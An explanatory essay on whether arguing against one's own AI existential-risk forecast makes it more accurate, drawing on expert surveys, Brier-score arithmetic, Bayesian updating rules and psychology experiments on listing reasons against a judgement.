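# Does arguing against your own AI risk forecast make it more accurate?

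## What is an AI risk forecast, and what would make one more accurate?

An AI risk forecast is an estimate, from 0% to 100%, of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a particular harm by a particular date. For example, a forecaster might put a 20% chance on AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts of this event from eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, who spent eight weeks in 2023 comparing arguments. At the end, the worried group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

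People often advise forecasters to argue against a number like this and then revise it. In *Can you give examples of how these techniques helped you be better at forecasting?*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many AI risk forecasters write, suggests taking the futures you think unlikely, arbitrarily swapping their likelihoods with those of the futures you expect, and working out what that would imply about the present. This takes about an hour. Checking whether the revised number is better than the first requires defining what would make a number better.

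Forecasters use numbers because people interpret words like "probable" differently. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* recounts how Sherman Kent, who worked on American intelligence estimates, asked 23 NATO analysts to turn such words into percentages, and found that "probable" could mean 30% to one person and 80% to another. The economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, is less keen on numbers for AI catastrophe, which people in the field call P(doom), and suggests that forecasters "just make up a number". Some surely do, but anyone can still measure how far off a made-up number was, which isn't possible with a phrase like "quite worrying".

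### How far apart the forecasts are

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of those answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question has no end date, and "disempowerment" could cover a world where everybody is alive but machines make all the decisions.

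The Forecasting Research Institute used a different threshold in a newer survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. The median was 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. At today's population, the threshold is more than 800 million deaths, which is still far short of extinction. So the forecaster who gives a 20% chance of extinction or collapse is giving twice the probability that the median expert gave, in the rapid case, to a much less severe event.

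Public figures' forecasts are even harder to compare. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes several. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20% for extinction caused by AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a longer list, which goes up to 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that many of these people never gave a time frame and don't mean the same thing by "doom".

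Even within a single survey, answers shift with the wording. Grace and colleagues asked another random group, of 661 researchers, how likely it is that human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, double the first group's. Yet this narrower event can't be more likely, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to that outcome. The doubling exaggerates the difference between the groups, though. In the first group 47% gave an answer of at least 10%, and in the second 51% did. Because people favour round numbers, that small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, argues in its *FAQ* that the similarity of the answers across four wordings is a sign that the finding is robust. That seems right for the claim that the median researcher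 sees at least a 5% risk.

Forecasts can change with the way a question is asked. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents to split 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, the mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the stand-alone question. Answers about timing differed even more. Respondents who had to name the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outdoing human workers at every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed future years implied 34 years.

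Forecasts also depend on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event averaged 50.5% on a lightly reworded version of the researchers' question. The organisers had added a remark about AI development going "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank box, but the audience was also not a random sample, since they had chosen to attend a talk on AI extinction. A lower threshold for catastrophe also leads to high probabilities over much shorter periods. In *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, the definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk on their list each had a more than 10% chance of causing such an outcome within five years.

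In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question had a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little. Thinking may have raised their estimates, or people who were already worried may have done more of it. We can't tell which from a survey taken once, so the advice to think harder needs to be tested with experiments.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

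Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, each give probabilities for the same ten yes-or-no questions. Once all ten resolve, the score for each forecast is the squared difference between the probability, written as a decimal, and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecaster's average over all ten questions is their Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, and a lower score is better.

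| Question | Happened? | Ana says | Ana's squared gap | Ben says | Ben's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 2 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 3 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 4 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 5 | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | 5% | 0.9025 |
| 6 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 7 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 8 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
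| 9 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 10 | No | 80% | 0.64 | 95% | 0.9025 |
| **Average** | | | **0.16** | | **0.1825** |

Ben scores better than Ana on eight of the ten questions, but his overall score is worse because his two misses outweigh his lead on the other eight.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Ana said 20% five times and one of those events happened; she said 80% five times and four happened. Her calibration on these ten is perfect. Ben said 5% about events of which a fifth came true, so he is overconfident: his probabilities are more extreme than his record justifies. (The same word covers people who give ranges that are too narrow.)

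Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. Ana and Ben discriminate equally well, because they sorted the questions into the same two groups. A third forecaster who says 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated, since half the events happened, but would have no discrimination and would score 0.25.

The Brier score combines discrimination and calibration. A forecaster who gives the overall frequency of 50% every time scores 0.25. Discrimination lowers that score by the average squared distance between the frequency in each pile (20% or 80%) and the overall 50%, which is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. Bad calibration raises it by the average squared distance between the forecast for each pile and the frequency in that pile. Ana's calibration penalty is zero, so she scores 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. Ben's is 0.15 squared, or 0.0225, so he scores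 0.1825.

Arguing with yourself could improve your forecasts in two ways. It could make Ben humbler about every question, so that he says 80% where he used to say 95%, without learning anything about any particular one. Or it could help Ana notice that question 10 belonged in the other pile, which takes real information about question 10. It could also do harm. If Ana hears that everyone is overconfident and lowers her 80% to 65%, her score gets worse.

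### Why a single event can't settle it

All of this needs a pile of resolved questions. The forecast for 2100 is one question, and it resolves once.

If no catastrophe happens by 2100, the forecaster who said 20% scores 0.04, and a sceptic who said 0.12% scores almost zero, which is lower and therefore better. But the first forecaster also gave this outcome an 80% chance, so an onlooker who started out undecided between the two should favour the sceptic by only about 56 to 44. If a catastrophe does happen, the sceptic's score will be very bad, but there may be nobody left to calculate it.

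Ten such events would not be enough either. If a forecaster correctly gives each of ten unrelated events a 20% chance, there is still an 11% chance that none of them happens. Weather forecasters avoid this problem because they make thousands of forecasts and learn the result of each a day later. A forecast about 2100 is a low-feedback forecast, which means that outcomes come too late or too rarely for the forecaster to learn from them.

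Insurers price rare events by counting similar ones. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that this can't be done for AI risk because there is no reference class, meaning a set of comparable past cases, and so no way to justify a particular figure to a sceptic. The essay objects to using these numbers in public policy, but not to forecasting as an academic activity. It is hard to disagree that the reference class is missing. That leaves indirect evidence, which means checking how well a person or method does on questions that do resolve and hoping that the skill carries over to AI risk.

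There has been one direct test of whether short-run accuracy is a guide to long-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyzes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest between domain experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. By the time of the analysis, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with what people believed about catastrophe by 2100, so knowing who the best short-run forecasters are does not tell you whose long-run forecast to trust.

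On the AI questions alone, domain experts were more accurate than superforecasters. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI results of this kind, the superforecasters averaged 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. This is weak evidence that the experts, who were more worried about AI, are also right about 2100. Four questions about the same fast-moving trend are closer to one observation than to four, and a person can underrate the speed of AI progress and still be right that it won't kill everyone. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

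### Three methods and what they could change

Researchers have tested three main ways of bringing in the opposing case.

Consider-the-opposite is an instruction to think of reasons why your judgement might be wrong, or to ask how you would judge if the evidence pointed the other way. The forecaster does this alone and isn't asked for a second number. If the forecaster does revise, the new number replaces the old one.

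In dialectical bootstrapping, the forecaster always makes a second estimate. A forecaster who first said 20% assumes that this is wrong, asks what they overlooked, and makes a new estimate from different considerations. If the new estimate is 4%, they report the average, 12%. They don't have to believe the 4%, but averaging helps only if its error is different enough from the error in the 20%. Psychologists call several estimates from one person an inner crowd.

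In devil's advocacy, a group assigns a member other than the forecaster to argue against the 20% forecast, whatever that member privately thinks. The advocate raises objections, usually without giving a probability of their own, and the others decide what to do with them. In authentic dissent, by contrast, the critic holds the opposing view.

It isn't obvious what arguing against a probability means. Someone who gives catastrophe a 20% chance already thinks it probably won't happen. They could look for reasons the number is too high or too low, and that choice may decide which way the forecast moves before they have considered any.

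Arguing against a forecast may visibly change it without making it more accurate. If the best possible evidence would support a probability of *p*, and the forecaster says *q*, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster can affect only the second term. Moving from 20% to 12% lowers that term from 0.0225 to 0.0049 if *p* is 5%, but raises it from 0.01 to 0.0324 if *p* is 30%. Honest self-criticism can therefore make a forecast worse, and for forecasts about 2100, nobody knows which case holds.

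Arguing against a forecast can also make the forecaster more or less sure of it without changing the number. Kauk found that language models gave about the same estimates of extinction risk at their maximum reasoning setting as at the medium setting, but the top of their 90% range was 2.7 percentage points higher. People can become more sure instead. A forecaster who starts with a very uncertain 20% may finish still at 20% but more confident, feeling that the number has survived a challenge. That extra confidence is unjustified if the forecaster picked the objections and found them easy to answer.

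## When can an opposing estimate reduce error?

A forecaster who argues against their own forecast ends up with two estimates, and averaging them can reduce error even if the second is less accurate than the first. The condition under which averaging helps is easiest to work out for an ordinary quantity, such as the year of a historical event, because the estimates can be compared with a true value.

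### How wrong the second estimate can be

Say the first estimate is too high by *e*. The second has an error of *d*, which is positive if it is too high and negative if it is too low. The average then has an error of (*e* + *d*)/2. It beats the first estimate if that error lies between −*e* and *e*. Doubling everything and subtracting *e* gives the condition on the second estimate:

−3*e* < *d* < *e*

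Averaging a second estimate with the first reduces error when the second falls within what Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, call the gain range. If the true value is 100 and the first estimate is 110, any second estimate between 70 and 110 reduces the error. A second estimate of 80 is twice as wrong as the first, but the average is 95, which is off by 5 instead of 10. At 70, the average is 90, so the error is still 10. A second estimate of 120 is also off by 20, but the average is 115, which increases the error to 15.

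The difference between the 80 and the 120 is bracketing, which means that the first and second estimates fall on opposite sides of the true value. When that happens, the second estimate can be almost three times as wrong as the first and still help. Otherwise, it helps only if it is more accurate than the first. Forecasters can't tell whether they have bracketed the truth, and it may not happen often. In Herzog and Hertwig's experiment with historical dates, people's first and opposing estimates bracketed the true date 13.6% of the time.

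The gain range also shrinks as the first estimate improves. The range is 40 wide if the first estimate is off by 10, but only 8 wide if it is off by 2. An opposing estimate can therefore more easily increase the error when the first estimate is good.

Instead of averaging the two numbers, you could try to pick the better one. If the true value is 100 and you pick at random between 110 and 80, your expected error is 15, compared with 5 for the average. With 110 and 120, the expected error is 15 either way. Averaging never has a larger expected error than picking at random, and a later paper, Herzog and Hertwig's *Think Twice and Then* (2014), treats it as a hedge because the further apart the two numbers are, the more you can lose by picking the wrong one. But averaging can still be worse than keeping your first number. Someone who started at 110 and averaged it with 120 would have increased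 their error from 10 to 15.

### Noise and bias

Part of a person's error is noise, which would come out differently if they made the estimate again on another day. The rest is bias, which would stay the same. Suppose two estimates have the same bias and equally large noise, with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between the noise in one and the noise in the other is ρ. A single estimate has a mean squared error of bias² + σ². The average of the two has:

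bias² + σ²(1 + ρ)/2

The second term is the variance of the averaged noise, (σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²)/4. If each estimate has a bias of 10 and a σ of 10, one estimate has a mean squared error of 200. Averaging two reduces this to 150 if their noise is uncorrelated, and to 190 if the correlation ρ is 0.8. The error can't fall below 100 however many estimates you add, because averaging doesn't reduce a bias they all share.

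Herzog and Hertwig assume that somebody who answers the same question twice will draw on roughly the same knowledge and so repeat the same bias. Asking for an opposing estimate is meant to prevent this. If the first estimate has a bias of +10 and the second has a bias of −6, their average has a bias of +2, and the squared bias falls from 100 to 4. If the second has a bias of +14 instead, the average has a bias of +12, and the squared bias rises to 144.

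*Think Twice and Then* uses the number of hairs on a human head to show how a second estimate might have a different error from the first. You could multiply your guess at hair density by your guess at the area it covers, then wonder whether the density was too low and estimate again with a higher one. The second estimate has a different error in the density but the same error in the area.

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5%. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he recalls that he had also given a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then, which implies a risk of about 8% if they do. Many AI risk forecasts have the same structure. If someone argues against the 5% by challenging only the 8%, their new estimate will keep any error in the 65%. Two people are less likely to share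 that error. Herzog and Hertwig think the errors in one person's estimates will probably never be as independent as the errors in different people's estimates, because it is hard to move away from your own first estimate.

### The same sums with probabilities

A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so a 20% forecast can't be compared with a true value the way an estimate of 110 can be compared with a true value of 100. The closest substitute is the probability that the best possible evidence would support, because the avoidable part of a forecast's expected Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and that probability. Whichever of two forecasts is closer to this probability has the better expected score, and they tie if it is halfway between them.

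A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 2% chance might argue the other side and reach 30%. The plain average of the two estimates is 16%. Moving from 2% to 16% helps only if the best-supported chance is above 9%, the midpoint between them.

A worried forecaster who starts at 20% might argue the other side and reach 1%. The average is 10.5%, which is better than 20% only if the best-supported chance is below 15.25%. In both cases, the break-even point is a quarter of the way from the first estimate to the opposing one.

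Some forecasters prefer to average log-odds instead of probabilities. They convert each probability to odds, average the logarithms, and convert the result back to a probability. A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49, and a 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. Averaging the logarithms is the same as multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, which gives odds of about 0.094 to 1, or a probability of about 8.6%. This is much closer to the original 2% than the plain average of 16% is, and it is a better estimate than 2% if the best-supported chance is above about 5.3%.

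For the worried forecaster, log-odds averaging gives 4.8%. This is a bigger move than the plain average produces, and it helps only if the best-supported chance is below about 12.4%. When two different estimates are both under 50%, their log-odds average is always lower than their plain average, so the choice of method favours one side of the argument. Forecasters should choose the method before seeing either result, because otherwise they can pick the answer they like.

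If you think 2% and 30% are equally likely to be right, your probability of the event is their plain average, 16%. Few sceptics would find the two equally likely after an hour of arguing with themselves, but averaging can help even if they don't. If those are the only two candidates, the plain average has a better expected score than the original 2% as long as the sceptic gives the 30% more than a one-in-four chance of being right. With the log-odds average, a chance of about 12% is enough.

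The table shows the avoidable penalty before and after plain averaging, for three possible values of the best-supported chance.

| Best-supported chance | Sceptic moves from 2% to 16% | Worried forecaster moves from 20% to 10.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.0004 → 0.0144 (worse) | 0.0256 → 0.0042 (better) |
| 12% | 0.0100 → 0.0016 (better) | 0.0064 → 0.0002 (better) |
| 18% | 0.0256 → 0.0004 (better) | 0.0004 → 0.0056 (worse) |

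Both people's estimates become more accurate if the best-supported chance is between 9% and 15.25%. Outside that range, one estimate becomes more accurate and the other less, and neither person can tell which is theirs. The exercise moves the two estimates towards each other, which helps if the higher one was too high or the lower one too low, but makes an estimate that was about right less accurate.

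A forecaster puts many events at 2%, argues the other side of each, and moves them all to 16%. If she was calibrated at 2%, the move adds 0.0196 to her average Brier score on those questions. If she was overconfident and 15% of the events happen, the move cuts the avoidable part of that score from 0.0169 to 0.0001. Her discrimination improves only if the opposing estimate varies with the quality of the opposing case, for example if she reaches 30% where the case is good and 3% where it is poor.

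A sceptic who moves from 2% to 16% corrects for overconfidence, but a worried forecaster who moves from 20% to 10.5% makes their forecast more extreme. Evidence that people are generally overconfident therefore supports the sceptic's revision but not the worried forecaster's.

### If you can predict the shift, you should already have made it

Suppose the worried forecaster knows, before starting, that arguing the other side will bring the number down to about 10%. Why say 20% now?

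A Bayesian, someone whose beliefs follow the laws of probability as evidence comes in, expects their future probability to equal their present one on average. A forecaster at 20% might see a one-in-four chance of finding a strong objection, which would lower their forecast to 5%, and a three-in-four chance of finding none, which would raise it to 25%. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 20%. If it were 10%, the forecaster would expect to say 10% on average after looking for objections, and could say 10% now.

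*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the rule as a basic property of beliefs. Metodiev's *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) cites versions by Goldstein (1983) and van Fraassen (1984). Statisticians call such beliefs a martingale, a term also used for a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

Carlsmith shows that you can sometimes predict which way your estimate will move, although people often take the rule to mean that you can't. If you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open the newspaper, you should be 99% sure that your confidence will rise. That doesn't justify raising it before you read the paper, because the 99% chance of a one-point rise is balanced by a 1% chance of a 99-point fall.

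In another of his examples, which he credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace, you are on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. After a mile, you will either see a sign saying there is no waterfall or see no sign. You should expect to see no sign, which would raise your risk to 10%. But there is a 20% chance that you see the sign and your risk drops to zero, so the average of your possible later estimates is still 8%. Similarly, somebody who thinks advanced AI will probably arrive and will probably be safe can reasonably expect to get a bit more worried before getting less worried.

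Carlsmith points out that you should never think there is more than a one-in-*x* chance that your probability will grow *x*-fold, since otherwise the average of your possible future estimates would be higher than your current one. Moving from 2% to 16% is an eightfold increase, so a sceptic who really believes 2% should give at most a 12.5% chance to ending up at 16% or higher. If they know that the exercise will take them to 16% every time, either the 2% or the 16% isn't what they believe.

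Downward moves are less constrained. Without contradicting their current forecast, the worried forecaster could see up to an 89% chance that their estimate will fall from 20% to 10.5%, but the chance could be that high only if they would become certain of catastrophe in the other 11% of cases.

Ignoring the rule can cost money, at least in principle. Carlsmith imagines somebody who thinks they would put doom at 20% if a future AI model turned out to be "scary smart". They agree to sell, in that case, a ticket that pays $100 if doom happens, for $30. The model arrives, it is scary smart, and they find that they now believe 50%. They have to sell for $30 something they value at $50. (How anyone would collect the $100 is another matter.)

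If a forecaster can predict the shift, the first number may have been one-sided. Carlsmith thinks this happened to him. Soon after publishing his 5% estimate, he imagined looking at a machine that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, and realised that he expected to be much more than 8% scared. He more than doubled his estimate. By the rule, he should have given less than a 50% chance in 2021 to an increase that large, and he doubts that he had received enough new evidence to justify it. He concluded that the 5% had been too low, and that it is best to "just say oops" rather than defend an old number for consistency.

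The forecaster may also simply be complying with the instruction. Someone who has to argue for a higher number will produce one. In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst describes having Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* and Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the 21st Century* on his shelf. He could predict that Pinker would make him more optimistic about the economic system and that Piketty would make him less so, but which book he picked up first was no evidence about the economy.

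One way to tell the two apart is to argue in both directions, on separate occasions. If a forecaster at 20% lowers the estimate after arguing for a lower number and raises it by as much after arguing for a higher one, the instruction probably caused both changes. If they lower it both times, the 20% was probably too high in their own judgment.

Researchers can also use the rule to test forecasters without knowing the right answers. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) compares movement, the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability over time, with the fall in that person's uncertainty. Uncertainty is the probability multiplied by one minus the probability. For a Bayesian, movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average. Among more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011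 and 2014, there was 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty could account for. On this measure, excess movement means that probabilities tend to drift back towards 50%.

That suggests these forecasters often went too far towards 0% or 100% and could have scored better with less extreme probabilities. It mildly supports a sceptic moving up from 2%, but not a worried forecaster moving down from 20%. However, this is an average over political questions that resolved within a few years, and it may not hold for a forecast about 2100. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to language models by checking whether a model's starting probability predicts how that probability will change.

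### Arguments nobody has thought of yet

The rule assumes that you are a perfect Bayesian who has already worked out everything your evidence implies, but no real person has done this. Arguing with yourself gives you no new evidence about the world, so it would not change a perfect Bayesian's forecast.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, separate two kinds of uncertainty. Thinking longer won't tell you how a coin landed, but it can and should change your mind about whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must already be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Under the classic standard of rationality, nobody should be able to sell you a set of bets that is sure to lose. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same researchers, notes that a bookmaker can do this by knowing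 just one logical fact that you don't.

An AI risk forecast is uncertain both because nobody knows what future AI systems will be like and because nobody has worked out everything that follows from what we know about present ones. So a forecaster can reasonably go from 20% to 12% in an afternoon without reading any news.

You may not know beforehand whether more thinking will raise or lower your forecast, because you don't know which side an argument will favour until you've thought of it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an idealised reasoner that has limited time to think and trusts its later beliefs more than its present ones. Under the heading "No Expected Net Update", they prove that even this reasoner should, in the long run, expect no net change in its beliefs. They call their method "ultimately impractical", and a long-run proof can't show that someone who expects their forecast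 to move in one direction over an afternoon is mistaken. But it does suggest that having more thinking to do isn't, by itself, a reason to expect your forecast to rise or fall.

Carlsmith also warns against taking the rule too literally. He imagines someone being pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10^50, then change it to one in 10^40, and the questioner objects that a good Bayesian would have given such a jump less than a one-in-a-billion chance. But the person was just making up small numbers and had no worked-out expectations about what they would think next.

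He reports that his own worry about AI varies from day to day, and passes on Grace's suggestion that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. If that's right, each day's forecast reflects a varying part of what the person knows, and averaging several forecasts should remove some of the random error. Arguing the other side may then help just by reminding forecasters of considerations they already knew but weren't thinking about.

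Dorst goes further and argues that a predictable shift can be rational. His example is a word puzzle, a string of letters with gaps that has a 50% chance of having a solution. If you find a word, you know there is a solution, but if you don't, you can't be sure what to think, because you may have missed something obvious. In his model, people find half of the words that exist, and those who find one become 100% confident that there is a solution. Those who find none should drop to a third if there is no word, but rise to two thirds if there is one, because the string looks like a word even though they can't place it. Each of these shifts is towards the truth, yet average confidence is expected to rise from 50% to 58%.

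The standard Bayesian answer is that someone who finds nothing has learned only that, so their estimate should fall to a third whether or not there was something to find. This brings the expected estimate back to 50%. Dorst replies that this leaves out the hard part of the puzzle, which is that people pick up hints they can't identify with certainty. Whether he is right depends on how well people respond to such hints, which could be quite different for missing letters and for arguments about AI.

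Looking for a flaw in an argument is a similar search. You can recognize a flaw when you find one, but finding none may only mean you didn't look hard enough. If Dorst is right, a worried forecaster who looks for flaws in the case for catastrophe should expect to lower their estimate somewhat, and may still be more accurate for having looked. But he also proves that a long series of such searches, each of which you expect to improve your accuracy, can predictably lead you to a view you would have thought wrong at the start. A forecaster who looks for flaws in the same side's case every month could end up far from 20% without ever making an obvious mistake.

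## Does listing reasons against a judgement reduce overconfidence?

Listing reasons you might be wrong is simpler than making a second estimate, and psychologists have been testing it for longer. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 73 paid volunteers a quiz with two possible answers to each question, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. They chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty.

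Participants answered ten questions in the ordinary way. For ten more, they first filled in a table with every reason they could think of for and against each answer, and rated how strong each reason was. Gut feelings and vague memories counted as reasons. This took about three minutes per question.

Without the table, the volunteers were 72% confident on average and right 62.9% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. With it, they were 69.7% confident and right 66.9% of the time, so their overconfidence fell to 2.8 points. Their Brier score improved to 0.209 from 0.246, which is hardly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

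Better calibration accounts for 0.017 of the 0.037 improvement. More correct answers account for about 0.012 and better discrimination for about 0.009, though either of these last two gains could be due to chance.

### One reason for, or one reason against

The table had spaces for reasons on both sides, so this experiment couldn't show which kind helped. Koriat and colleagues therefore gave 200 new volunteers 30 ordinary questions, then 30 more that required written reasons. For each of these, the volunteers chose an answer, wrote their reasons and then stated their confidence. One group wrote the best reason for their answer, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each.

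Writing a reason in favour of a judgement barely changed overconfidence, which went from 9.8 points to 9.4, presumably because people think of supporting reasons without prompting. In the group that wrote a reason against, overconfidence fell from 7.4 points to 5.2. That fall could be due to chance, but the calibration penalty in the group's Brier score also fell, from 0.015 to 0.009, and this change was statistically significant.

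Koriat and colleagues concluded that only reasons against an answer help, but their figures are less clear-cut. In the group that wrote one reason of each kind, the calibration penalty fell from 0.012 to 0.006, an equally large improvement that wasn't statistically significant. Another 44 people wrote one reason for each answer before choosing between them, and their calibration didn't improve.

Many people also found it hard to argue against their own answer. Koriat and colleagues dropped 11 of the 66 people in that group because they had written mostly supporting reasons, though the calibration result still holds with them included. When people had to write one reason of each kind, the reason against was often just a qualification of the reason in favour. Someone forecasting AI risk could easily do the same by writing "AI will probably cause a catastrophe, but it might take longer than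 I think", which barely argues against the forecast.

Practice is unlikely to explain the gains. Everybody answered the ordinary questions first, but the people who wrote reasons in favour had just as much practice and didn't improve.

### Later attempts with quiz questions

In 1983 Lichtenstein tried again with another psychologist, Ruth Beyth-Marom. Their volunteers listed supporting and contradicting reasons for ten items before answering them. This did not improve calibration, according to *The Psychology of Confidence* (1983), the final report on a research programme at Perceptronics, the company where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff worked. However, people who had two answers to compare were less overconfident than people who judged a single answer true or false.

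*Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) reports two more tests. In the first, students answered eight four-choice questions, and some had to write two reasons for answers they had rejected. These students got 44.2% right, compared with 37.6% for students who wrote nothing, but they were no less confident. In the second, 129 members of an online panel answered ten two-choice questions in the ordinary way, then ten more for which they also gave reasons for the rejected answer. Their confidence fell by two points, but they got no more answers right.

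| Test | What people wrote | Overconfidence without it | Overconfidence with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koriat and colleagues, first experiment | Every reason for and against both answers | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Koriat and colleagues, second experiment | One reason against their answer | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| Koriat and colleagues, second experiment | One reason for and one against | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |
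| Walters and colleagues, four answers | Two reasons for rejected answers | 23.5 points | 17.2 points |
| Walters and colleagues, two answers | Two reasons for the rejected answer | 4.5 points | 3.4 points |

Overconfidence fell in every row, but only the fall in the first row was statistically significant. This pattern is more likely if there is a small real benefit than if there is none. However, Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein's result casts doubt on the first row, which is the most impressive, because they also collected reasons on both sides.

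### Humbler or better informed?

If people learn something about a question by listing reasons against their answer, a strong reason should lower their confidence more than a weak one. In Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, volunteers rated the strength of their reasons. Confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer. Its correlation with the strength of the first reason against that answer was −0.02, meaning people were about as confident after writing down a strong objection as after a weak one.

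Koriat and colleagues' explanation is that having to write reasons against an answer makes people less confident in all their answers, but they still use the supporting reasons to decide which answers to be more confident in. Lowering confidence overall would help an overconfident forecaster like Ben, but not a well-calibrated one like Ana.

Reasons against did have some influence earlier, when people were choosing an answer. The correlation then was 0.29, compared with 0.64 for reasons in favour. So it may be better to list objections before settling on a number, although it is too late for someone who has been giving the same AI risk forecast for years to do that.

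Perceptronics raises another explanation, that people who keep reading "think of why you might be wrong" may take it as a hint to write lower numbers, however confident they feel. One reason to doubt this is that plain warnings about overconfidence don't make people less overconfident. But in a 1982 study, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein counted reason-listing among the methods that may have worked by suggesting how people should change their numbers.

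People who know about overconfidence can also overcorrect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 general-knowledge questions to eight academics who studied probability judgement and to 12 people with no training. The untrained people were overconfident, and the academics were notably underconfident. An AI risk forecaster who has read the same literature could become underconfident too.

It also matters which way the listed reasons would move the forecast. A forecaster who gives catastrophe a 20% chance is like a quiz-taker who has chosen "no catastrophe" with 80% confidence. If they list reasons why AI won't cause a catastrophe, they are supporting the answer they have already chosen, which didn't help Koriat and colleagues' volunteers. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 2% chance and lists reasons to expect one is arguing against their chosen answer, which did seem to help.

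This may be too literal. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% probably thinks of themselves as worried, and may see the case against catastrophe as the opposing one. Koriat and colleagues suspected that the wording of a question affects which reasons people rely on, and suggested asking for the probability that an answer is wrong. But the quiz results, as they stand, don't support arguing a 20% forecast down to 12%.

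### Correcting a bias

Other experiments measured bias, here meaning treating one side of a question more favourably than the other. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two, with 150 participants in total. In one, participants judged new evidence on a social issue, where people tend to be less critical of findings they like. In the other, they tested a hypothesis about somebody's personality.

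The researchers got some participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them material that made the opposite possibility more obvious. They told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair.

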